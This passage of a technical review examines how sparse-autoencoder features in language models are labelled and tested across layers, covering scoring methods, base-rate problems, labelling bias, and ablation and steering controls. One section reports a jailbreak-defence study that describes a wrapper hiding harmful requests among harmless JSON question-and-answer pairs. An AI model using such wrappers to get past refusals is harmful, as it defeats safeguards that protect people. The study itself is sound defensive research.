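The usual procedure goes back to Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. After writing a label, GPT-4 used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token in a set of texts, a step known as simulation. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A correlation depends mostly on the largest values. Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 4, and a model using the label predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.90, although the model predicted no activation on one of the two tokens where the feature fired.

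*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo and colleagues, introduced two scores based on simpler judgements. In detection, a language model reads the label and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In one example from the fuzzing prompt, the label is about the tight end, a position in American football. Marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence about football coaches is not. Fuzzing can therefore catch a label that fits the passage but not the words on which the feature fires.

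None of these scores compares the label with a simpler alternative. The random models in Heap and colleagues and the best partly random dictionaries in Korznikov and colleagues could score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### Rare firings and broad labels

Suppose a feature activates only on the word "insulin", which appears in 0.1% of passages, and a labelling model calls it "medicine", the subject of 3% of passages. A balanced test might use 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random passages that don't. The label would match all 100 activating passages and about three of the others, so its accuracy would be 98.5%. But only one in 30 medical passages in the corpus activates the feature, so the label is far too broad despite its high score.

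The general problem is the base rate, or how often the feature fires. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens on which it fires. Let $s$ be the label's sensitivity, the share of firings it picks out, and $c$ its specificity, the share of other tokens it correctly leaves out. Then the share of the label's picks that are real firings is

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

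A label with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right about 90% of the tokens it picks out on a balanced test, but only about 0.9% of them if the feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. In a million tokens, the label would pick out 900 of the 1,000 where the feature fires, along with 99,900 of the 999,000 where the feature doesn't fire.

| Specificity | Share of the label's picks that are real firings |
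|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 8.3% |
| 99.9% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

A small test can't distinguish between the lower rows. Even if a label makes no mistakes on 100 random passages, its true error rate on such passages could be as high as 3%.

An auditor who sees the feature fire can infer that the label probably fits, because the label covers 90% of firings. It is much less reliable to infer that the feature will fire because a text fits the label, but a claim about a layer needs this second inference. If a feature represents medicine, it should fire when a text is about medicine, whatever words the text uses. The problem can also differ between layers. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, a feature that fires on 1% of all tokens fires on 8.3% of the tokens that fit its label, compared with 0.9% for a feature that fires on 0.1% of all tokens. Labels at two layers could therefore get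 the same score on a balanced test even though this share differs ninefold.

### An early check on high-scoring labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced for 300 neurons, sampled from the 0.6% whose labels scored highest (at least 0.8). For each neuron, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fires and asked the language model whether the label covers that text.

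On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples their labels covered, and 50% of the examples on which they fired fit their labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday", and one for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the errors may involve very weak activations.

Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), so a study can't find the accurate labels by keeping only the highest scores. The score may still be useful over its full range, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

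Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect score. The score used ten texts per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. A neuron that fires only on "2000" might have the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the test can reveal this only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 10,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.05%.

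The error rates may not carry over to SAE features, which usually have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, but the flaw in the test does, because it comes from the choice of texts. The study also found that information about a concept can be spread widely through a layer. Probes trained on the 16 neurons in a layer whose labels came closest to a given concept reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for probes trained on 16 random neurons.

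### How far scores depend on the procedure

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's score changes when only the procedure changes. They used about 250 SAE features from one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they included purity, which measures whether a feature's high activations occur only with the concept in its label.

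The main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. When it is near 0, a feature's score under one version of the procedure doesn't help predict its score under another. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
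|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to most scores, but drawing new examples from the same corpus could reorder the features almost completely. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Differences in rankings between corpora are less clearly a fault, because a feature for legal language might well score differently on computer code, but rankings were also unstable between two corpora of general web text. Low agreement between rankings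 can also arise when features differ little in quality, because even modest noise can then change their order.

Average scores were steadier. In Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, while the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. A layer study that uses the same texts and procedure throughout can therefore compare averages with some confidence, at least for detection. It shouldn't present the ten best-scoring features at each layer as typical of that layer. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only one layer per model, so it is still unclear whether scores are equally stable at every depth.

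### How labelling can bias a chart

Most labelling models receive only a feature's strongest activations. For example, a feature might fire most strongly on "trial" in reports of court cases, and more weakly on the same word in reports about medicines and sports. A labelling model that receives the 20 strongest examples will probably produce the label "court proceedings". Examples that included the weaker activations would suggest a label for the word "trial".

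One label can also cover several meanings. If a feature fires on football scores and on Bible verses, its automatic label might be "numerical references", which sounds more general than either. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic labels in recent work are often too broad and don't reflect a feature's multiple meanings. If features in later layers have more unrelated meanings, their labels could become more general without the features becoming more abstract.

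Labelling models tend to reach for familiar concepts, as Llama did when it gave a label about authority to a random network's feature for "Stark". They also differ in which concepts they reach for. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Sripad Karne compared two sets of labels for features of Gemma-3-27B, one by Claude Sonnet and one by Gemini Flash Lite. The features had all fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Another Claude model then sorted the labels by whether they describe content or something else, such as spelling or a particular language. These are the shares that describe content:

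| Layer (of 62) | Labels by Claude Sonnet | Labels by Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 70% |
| 31 | 74% | 72% |
| 40 | 73% | 79% |
| 53 | 55% | 70% |

The share of content features drops sharply towards the end of the network with Claude's labels, but with Gemini's it peaks at layer 40 and then returns to its earlier level. Either column would make a plausible layer chart, yet the choice of labelling model changes the share at layer 53 by 15 percentage points.

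The prompt can affect the label even more directly. In one of its tests, *Beyond Token Scale* showed the labelling model whole passages of 128 tokens and instructed it to look for a shared topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, not a trigger token. This suited the test, which compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained on the average activation of a passage. But a layer study with the same prompt would probably find abstract labels even at layer 0. Guo and colleagues' prompt, which showed five tokens of context around each firing, has the opposite bias.

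Raters can introduce their own bias if they know which layer a feature comes from. Someone who expects late features to be abstract may accept the label "authority" for a late feature but look harder for a word the examples share when the feature is early. Researchers can easily prevent this by hiding the layer and mixing features from all depths.

### A depth profile without labels

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each feature's weights with the model's vocabulary instead of using a labelling model. On the input side, they measure how closely the direction a feature reads matches each token's embedding. On the output side, they measure which next tokens the feature's decoder direction makes more likely. A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

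The paper calls such features semantic, but many of them would count as token-level in this report. For example, the paper gives "http", "HTTP" and "https" as a suitable group of tokens. A reader who skimmed the paper for the share of semantic features at each depth could mistake a rise in token-level features for a rise in abstraction.

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the share that passes is high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share on the input side starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network, while the share on the output side starts near zero and rises to more than 50% at the last layer.

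A label written from the text that activates a feature can easily miss the feature's effect on the model's output. Many late Llama features might activate in varied contexts and get broad labels, yet mainly promote a few closely related tokens. The decline across layers in how well features match input token embeddings is harder to interpret. Features may stop responding to particular tokens, or later layers may represent those tokens in directions that no longer match the original embeddings.

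### The same meaning in three languages

Karne's main experiment checks features against a known meaning instead of a label. It uses 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational texts and travel guides, in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script.

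Every sentence also has a paraphrase, which Claude wrote and native speakers checked, and a partner of similar length on an unrelated subject. Karne recorded the features active at the last token of each text, at every layer of Gemma-3-27B, and compared the sets $F$ and $F'$ for two texts using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

This is the number of features active in both texts, divided by the number active in at least one. The following are averages over all layers.

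| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these, and meaning | 0.13 |

If each text activates 22 features, an overlap of 0.39 means that an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about 12 of them. Unrelated sentences share about five. The overlap peaks in the lower-middle layers at 0.57, which is about 16 shared features.

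This is some of the best evidence that SAE features can represent meaning. A network with random weights cannot connect an English word with its Russian translation, so the architecture alone is unlikely to produce the result. Shared numbers and punctuation could explain a little of it. The last token of most sentences is presumably a full stop, so features that respond only to the current token would overlap just as much between unrelated sentences.

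However, the overlap declines through the later layers after its peak, so it does not support a steady rise in abstraction. The decline is consistent with the network moving back from shared meanings towards the words of a particular language. The rough shape also appears in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B, and it persists across large changes in dictionary width and L0.

The choice of the last token matters more. When Karne averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, the results were erratic across layers, and when he took the maximum, overlap was close to 1 regardless of the texts. The model is most likely to represent the meaning of the whole sentence at the last token, so results from that token may not describe features at other positions.

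### How label errors change with depth

Karne then tested whether features fire where their labels imply they should. He took features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and kept those whose labels describe content. If such a feature tracks the content, it should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it does not. Labels were available for four layers, and the results here use Claude's labels.

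| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Serbian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

The error in the labels therefore depends on both the layer and the test, so no single correction would suit every layer. With depth, labels appear more reliable when tested on English paraphrases, where misses fall from 14.8% to 7.3%, but less reliable when tested on Serbian, where misses rise from 21.0% to 30.1%.

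In one of the missed cases, a layer 40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The Serbian misses may occur because the model saw little Serbian in training, especially in Cyrillic. Russian accounts for 6% to 7% of web pages in a large public crawl and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more than Cyrillic.

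Karne selected features that fire in English and Russian, which favours those languages in the comparison, so he treats the gap with Serbian as an upper bound. The selection favours neither Serbian script, yet the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses rises from 1.02 at layer 16 to 1.35 at layer 53.

The Serbian trend may also arise partly because late features are more selective, but selectivity can't explain all of it. A feature that fires on almost everything rarely misses, and the features fired on about 22% of unrelated English sentences at layer 16, compared with 5.5% at layer 53. In the results based on Gemini's labels, that share was about 18% at both layers, but the average Serbian miss rate still rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, while misses on English paraphrases fell from 13.6% to 7.9%.

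Karne also inspected 60 of the Serbian misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept it named was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a layer 31 feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label was already wrong in English, so the Serbian miss is not evidence that the feature fails to recognise emergency preparedness. This was a small check by one person who could see the layer, but it shows that a label can fit a feature's strongest examples and still be wrong about its ordinary firings.

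The experiment starts a quarter of the way through the network, so it can't show how reliable labels are in the earliest layers. When the expected feature doesn't fire, the model may still represent the meaning through a related feature.

### Rating abstraction blind

*Beyond Token Scale* describes a rating scheme that avoids several of these biases. The authors drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary, including features that would be hard to label. A language model saw ten strong activations of each feature, all from different documents, without knowing the type of SAE, the feature's number or the size of the activations. It then assigned one of three levels:

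- **0:** fewer than six of the examples follow any common rule.
- **1:** a surface rule, which needs no context, accounts for eight or more.
- **2:** a shared meaning or function best accounts for six or more.

A surface rule might refer to a particular token, a stock phrase, a name, punctuation, local grammar or the spelling of a programming command. The judge also had to determine whether a surface rule alone could explain the pattern. A feature counted as high-level only if it reached level 2 and no surface rule alone could explain its pattern.

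In ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, 17.2% of features passed, compared with 34.8% in SAEs trained to reconstruct the average activation of a passage. Each sample had 1,000 features, so chance could move these figures by only two or three percentage points. Temporal SAEs did no better than ordinary ones, at 16.8%, even though Bhalla and colleagues had found that temporal SAE features carry more information about a text's subject.

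Asking the judge about surface rules gives much better evidence of abstraction than a high-scoring label does. But the judge sees only texts that activate the feature strongly, and none where the feature's typical words appear without their usual meaning. If ten examples all concern illness and each contains a different medical word, the judge can't tell whether the feature responds to the subject or to a list of words. The instructions allow related words to appear alongside a high-level concept, so such a feature could pass as high-level.

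The paper also tests selected features on rewritten passages. For backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan for another, the SAE trained on passage averages recognised 66% of passages after the usual cue words were removed, while ordinary and Temporal SAEs recognised less than 5%. This suggests that the ratings reflect a real difference in behaviour, although the test was harder for the two token-level SAEs because the rewriting removed words that had strongly activated them.

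All of this concerns layer 21 of one model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so it shows no trend with depth. A layer study could use the same scheme on random features from every layer, with the layer hidden. It would also need to estimate the judge's error rates, because the base-rate problem returns when abstract features are rare. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of abstract features and 90% of the rest:

| Layer | Truly abstract | Rated abstract | Share of those ratings that are wrong |
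|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 14% | 68% |
| Late | 40% | 42% | 14% |

The chart would still show a rise, but of 28 percentage points instead of 35, and most of the "abstract" labels at the early layer would be wrong. Anyone who picked examples from that layer to show how early abstraction begins would probably include some mislabeled features.

### What better labelling can repair

Many of these faults may come from the labeling procedure rather than the features. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, dictionaries often contained a feature that detected a concept well, even when the feature labeled with that concept did not. Better tests and labels could close some of that gap.

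Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi replace random negative examples with sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. For the insulin feature, good choices would be sentences about diabetes tablets or blood tests. The label "medicine" wrongly predicts that these activate the feature, so the test can reject that label. The token injection experiments of Ma, Liang and colleagues are similar, but they test the feature rather than the label.

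The researchers also write each label as a set of components, so that it can cover a feature with several meanings, and revise it through a branching search. They report better explanations and find that the harder test exposes biases in existing methods. They then use their approach to study how the complexity of features and their number of meanings change across layers. Labels tested this way are a better basis for a claim about layers than labels nobody has tried to refute.

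Karne suggests drawing the strongest examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Both would help with a fault that can't be detected by testing only in English.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels features without using example texts. It inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tunes the layers after the insertion point to describe the direction in words. The trained system can label features it has not seen, including features from separately trained dictionaries and, with a small adapter, from other models. This removes the bias towards the strongest activations during labelling, but the system could still learn biases from the explanations used to train it. The decoder direction represents what a feature adds to the model's activations, so a label based on it could describe that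 contribution accurately and still be wrong about when the feature fires.

Better labels could raise or lower the number of features that a layer chart counts as abstract. Wu and colleagues found that the labels they used were skewed towards tokens and missed higher-level concepts, so correcting this bias would raise the number. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found that labels tend to be too broad, and narrowing them would lower it. If the balance between the two errors differs between early and late layers, relabelling could strengthen, flatten or reverse the trend across layers.

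## Whether the model uses the feature as its label says

Even a label that perfectly describes when a feature fires can be wrong about what the model does with it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which the neurons GPT-4 had labeled lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change its activation and see how the output changes.

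### Ablation and steering, step by step

Ablation removes a feature. The researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer and computes the feature activations. Wherever feature $j$ is active, the researcher subtracts what it contributes:

$$h' = h - a_j\,d_j$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $a_j$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. The remaining layers then run on the altered vector $h'$. The researcher compares the resulting logits, which are the model's scores for each next token, with those from an unaltered run. Any difference comes from the feature, because nothing else has changed.

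Steering usually strengthens a feature instead. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the new activation is

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j + s\,a_{\max}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the activation of the most active feature at that point and $s$ is a steering factor that the researcher chooses. The decoder turns the altered activations back into a vector, and the model continues from there. Because the model now receives a reconstruction, some of the change in its output may come from reconstruction error. Passing the unsteered activations through the SAE as well gives a fairer baseline.

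Ablation shows whether the output depends on a feature in texts where it fires, but it may show little if other features carry the same information. Steering can push a feature to levels the model never reaches on its own. The same paper describes a layer 8 feature in Gemma-2 that fires on the word "primary". When the researchers steered with it after "She saw a", moderate settings had no clear effect, and a high setting made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair worked much better. At its best setting, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, though at a higher setting it only repeated "hair".

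### Why success does not confirm the label

Steering with a feature labeled "backtracking" may make a reasoning model recheck its work only by making the word "Wait" more likely, as Lin and colleagues point out. Even a modest increase in one word's logit can have a large effect. Suppose a solution has ten places where the model could write "Wait", each with a probability of 2%. The chance of at least one "Wait" is then 18%. If steering raises the word's logit by 3 and doesn't change the others, the probability at each place rises to 29%, and the chance of at least one "Wait" rises to 97%. If the model usually rechecks its work after this word, the steered model will look much more careful.

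A better experiment would compare steering the feature to directly raising the logit of "Wait" until the word appears equally often. If both produce the same amount of rechecking, the increase in "Wait" is enough to explain the effect, without the label "backtracking". The label would be better supported if steering also made the model recheck using other phrases, or if the feature fired after mistakes in texts without any of the usual cue words.

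### The jailbreak-defence features

Lin and colleagues' audit of jailbreak-defence features shows that an intervention can be useful even when its explanation is wrong. Assogba and colleagues had selected features whose activation on a harmful request differed greatly depending on whether the request appeared alone or inside a jailbreak wrapper. When Lin and colleagues repeated the selection at layer 17 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 21 of the 25 selected features were start-of-text detectors.

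The selection method makes this less surprising. A wrapper puts other text before the request, so the request no longer starts at the first position. A feature that only marks the start of a text will therefore differ between the wrapped and unwrapped versions as reliably as one that responds to harmful intent.

The researchers then steered with each group separately. They used 404 harmful requests, both in plain form and inside a new type of wrapper that hides a request among harmless question-and-answer pairs in JSON, a data format. These are the shares of requests that the model successfully resisted:

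| Steering | Length of the added vector | New wrapper | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.511 | 0.963 |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| 21 start-of-text features | 2.04 | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| 4 content features | 2.40 | 0.504 | 0.954 |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 0.630 | 0.943 |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 0.775 | 0.966 |

The start-of-text features did slightly better than the full set against the new wrapper, but they made the model resist about 19 fewer of the plain requests, which would be odd if they represented recognition of harm.

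Steering with the full set of 25 features improves the defence by 38 percentage points over no steering. But steering with a random direction of the same length improves it by 26 points, so only 11 points depend on the choice of features. The advantage of the 21 start-of-text features is more convincing, because they beat a random direction of their own length by 28 points.

A steering experiment therefore needs a random control of the same length, and one random direction is not enough. In Lin and colleagues' reproduction of the original defence, another random direction reached only 0.567. Repeating the experiment with many random directions would show how often chance alone produces a given improvement. Random features from the same SAE would also be a useful control, because they point in directions the model is more likely to use.

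It is not clear why random directions help. Any disturbance may make the model worse at following a complicated wrapper. Researchers could check this by putting harmless requests in the same wrapper. If the steered model failed to answer those too, the apparent defence would be partly a loss of ability.

### Steering with the most nonlocal features

Lin and colleagues also tested whether steering with features that draw on more context improves reasoning. At layer 19 of the same DeepSeek model, they strengthened the 20% of features with the highest nonlocality and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems. They compared this with the lowest 20%, a random 20%, and a single feature that Galichin and colleagues had selected by its activity on reasoning words.

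| Features strengthened | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | – |
| Highest nonlocality | 91.1% | 4.6 points |
| Lowest nonlocality | 90.3% | 3.8 points |
| Random | 90.1% | 3.6 points |
| One reasoning feature | 90.4% | 3.9 points |

Steering random features produced 3.6 of the 4.6 points, so most of the gain was not due to nonlocality. The 90% confidence interval for the remaining point runs from 0.0 to 2.1. Lin and colleagues note that the gains occur only in a model whose unsteered output sometimes breaks down. Steering may therefore have prevented some breakdowns without improving the reasoning.

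The gain did not carry over to other models when the researchers tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many fields. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was 44.0% without steering, 43.7% with random features, 42.4% with the most nonlocal features and 38.8% with the least nonlocal. In Qwen3-8B, every result was within 1.5 points of the unsteered accuracy of 75.2%. Even in the DeepSeek model, random features did better than the most nonlocal ones on MMLU-Pro (60.8% against 56.7%), although that comparison used only 120 questions. Lin and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and don't claim that nonlocality predicts which features are useful for steering.

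The Gemma results also show that features can have a large causal effect without being abstract. When the researchers took the 5% of layer 20 features that used the least context (the least nonlocal) and strengthened them fivefold, accuracy fell to 8.3%. Accuracy was 41.5% when they did the same to random features and 40.7% when they did it to the most nonlocal features.

### Removing single-token features

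Cho and colleagues used ablation to test the simplest labels, those that name a single word. For this test they selected features without using activations, choosing those whose decoder direction was close to the embedding of one token and much less close to that of any other. They ablated each feature wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured how much the model's logit for the feature's token changed. The controls were other features from the same SAE with similar average activations.

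The tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of these layers, removing the single-token features lowered the logit for their tokens significantly more than removing the controls did. Of the 30 layers without a significant result, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B.

Cho and colleagues describe the features as causally necessary, but many of the effects are tiny. In Gemma-2-2B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, the median feature lowered the logit by 0.0024, which reduces the token's odds by about 0.2%. The averages are larger because a minority of features have strong effects. In the Gemma models, these averages grew with depth:

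| Model | SAE | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |

A logit change of −0.262 reduces a token's odds by about 23%, and one of −0.020 by 2%.

Effects on later layers followed the opposite pattern. Ablation in the first quarter of the network caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption downstream as ablation in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features support later processing while late ones shape the output directly. That is plausible, but in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total adds up the disruption in every later layer, this alone could produce much of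 the difference.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a different trend with depth. Its average effect on the logit weakened from −1.83 at layer 1 to −0.99 at layer 16 and −0.11 at layer 30. The method used to select features may explain this. Gemma uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, while Llama has separate sets, so a search based on Llama's input embeddings can miss late features that promote a token through its output vector. The search found 328 features at layer 1 and only one at layer 31.

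Part of the effect could also come from selecting features by direction, because a feature that points towards a token's output vector raises that token's logit almost by definition. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing single-token features with the other features whose alignment was closest to theirs. The single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. But the match was loose, especially in Llama, where the cosine similarities typically differed by 0.51. At layer 1 of Llama, the matched features already had an average effect of −1.32, compared with −1.91 for the single-token features.

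### When two SAEs disagree about the same token

The effect of removing a feature also depends on which SAE it comes from. For Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found 474 cases where a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer both had a feature for the same token. For each feature, they counted the later layers at which ablation significantly disrupted the token. They considered the two SAEs to agree if their counts were within two layers of each other.

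| Type of token | Pairs | Different tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 183 | 44 | 93% |
| Content words | 202 | 91 | 48% |
| Function words | 85 | 21 | 29% |
| All, including numbers | 474 | 157 | 62% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that function words are common enough for several features to share their representation, so each SAE can split that representation differently among its features. In one of their examples, the token "al" at layer 22, removing the Gemma Scope feature changed the logit by −0.38, which lowers the token's odds by 32%. In the same language model, removing the BatchTopK feature changed the logit by −2.72, which lowers the odds by 93%.

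The contrast with LlamaScope is larger but harder to interpret, because the figures come from different language models. Ablation at 92% to 100% of the starting layers disrupted at least one later layer with Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, compared with only 31% to 34% with LlamaScope. The number of active features can also change the measured effect within one SAE design. For example, at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, raising $K$ from 25 to 100 in a TopK SAE shrank the average logit change from −0.152 to −0.036. A layer study that compares causal effects therefore needs the same SAE design and training procedure at every depth, and should repeat the comparison with a different kind of SAE.

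### Input-side and output-side descriptions

The "al" example also shows why a single label can be inadequate. The Gemma Scope feature is labeled "the word et", so it probably fires on "et" and predicts "al", as in "et al." In that case, the label describes the feature's input but not its output.

A common way to find the output side is the logit lens, which compares a feature's decoder direction with the model's output vectors:

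$$\ell_j = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d_j)$$

Each row of $W_U$ is the output vector of one token, and LN is the model's final normalisation step. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest values in $\ell_j$.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The output score measures how much steering raises the probability of a promoted token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

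Features do change in kind with depth, but not necessarily from tokens to concepts. A low input score only means a feature fires on different tokens from the ones it promotes. The hair feature, for example, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Part of the rise in output scores may also come from the architecture, because fewer layers can alter a late feature's effect before it reaches the output. A random direction in the last layer would also promote its own top tokens, so computing output scores for random directions at each depth would show how much of the rise comes from the architecture alone.

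The output score is still useful for choosing features. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, steering at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.293 with unfiltered features and 0.546 with only those whose output score was at least 0.1, though prompting scored 1.075. If the filter also removed the rejected features' concepts from the benchmark, the comparison is biased toward the filtered set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports similar gains from this score in three models, and in one of them the average rose from 0.133 to 0.233. Ranking features by other statistics is less reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested improved steadily as researchers added more of the top-ranked features.

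Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared feature descriptions using an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate a feature according to its description and five that should not. In the output test, another language model read the description and three sets of generated text, one from steering with the feature and two from steering with random features, and had to pick the set that came from the feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream SAEs in Gemma-2, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test for 49% of features, compared with 57% for descriptions based on the tokens the feature promotes. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

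One of their examples is a feature that fires on text about business and financial competition but promotes the idea of war. Together, its inputs and outputs suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. They also found that output-based descriptions are often more abstract than input-based ones for the same features. A study that used input-based labels in early layers and output-based labels in late ones could therefore find a rise in abstraction that came only from the change in labelling method.

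### What "abstract" means near the output

Liu and Deng tested whether features that seem to promote a related group of tokens actually do. They ablated 100 of these features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the text on which each feature fired most strongly. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, the effect on the feature's top token was larger than that of a matched control. The median logit changes were 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. These effects are much larger than most in Cho and colleagues' study, partly because Liu and Deng measured each feature at its peak instead of averaging over all its firings.

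Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models passed the test for promoting a related group of tokens. Some of the rest may mainly control attention. Liu and Deng identified features that should affect which earlier positions the next layer reads from, and ablating them changed attention far more than ablating matched controls. Overall, features in the middle layers had the greatest potential to influence attention. A middle-layer feature with a vague label may therefore help move information between positions, rather than detect a token or represent an abstract concept.

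In late layers, a feature can fire in many contexts because the same word is likely to come next in all of them. For example, a feature that predicts "hair" might fire after "she brushed her long" and after "the barber cut his". It would have high token entropy because it fires on varied tokens, and inserting "hair" into an unrelated text might not activate it. It would count as abstract on both measures, even though its role is to produce one word.

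Distinguishing this feature from one that represents hair as a subject requires texts in which hair is either the subject or the likely next word, but not both. "The bullet missed him by a" may well continue with "hair", but the passage isn't about hair. "She washed it, dried it and tied it back with a" is about hair, but the next word is probably "ribbon". A prediction feature should fire at the end of the first text and a subject feature at the end of the second. Without a test like this, a chart of features grouped by the variety of their inputs will show late prediction features as abstract concepts.

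## One layer claim checked step by step

The claim in this example is invented. Researchers train one SAE at layer 3 of a language model and another at layer 20. They draw 100 features at random from each dictionary, the same number that Heap and colleagues scored per SAE, and use a language model to label each feature as abstract or not. It labels 12 features as abstract at layer 3 and 58 at layer 20. The researchers conclude that abstraction rises with depth by 46 percentage points.

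### Sampling error

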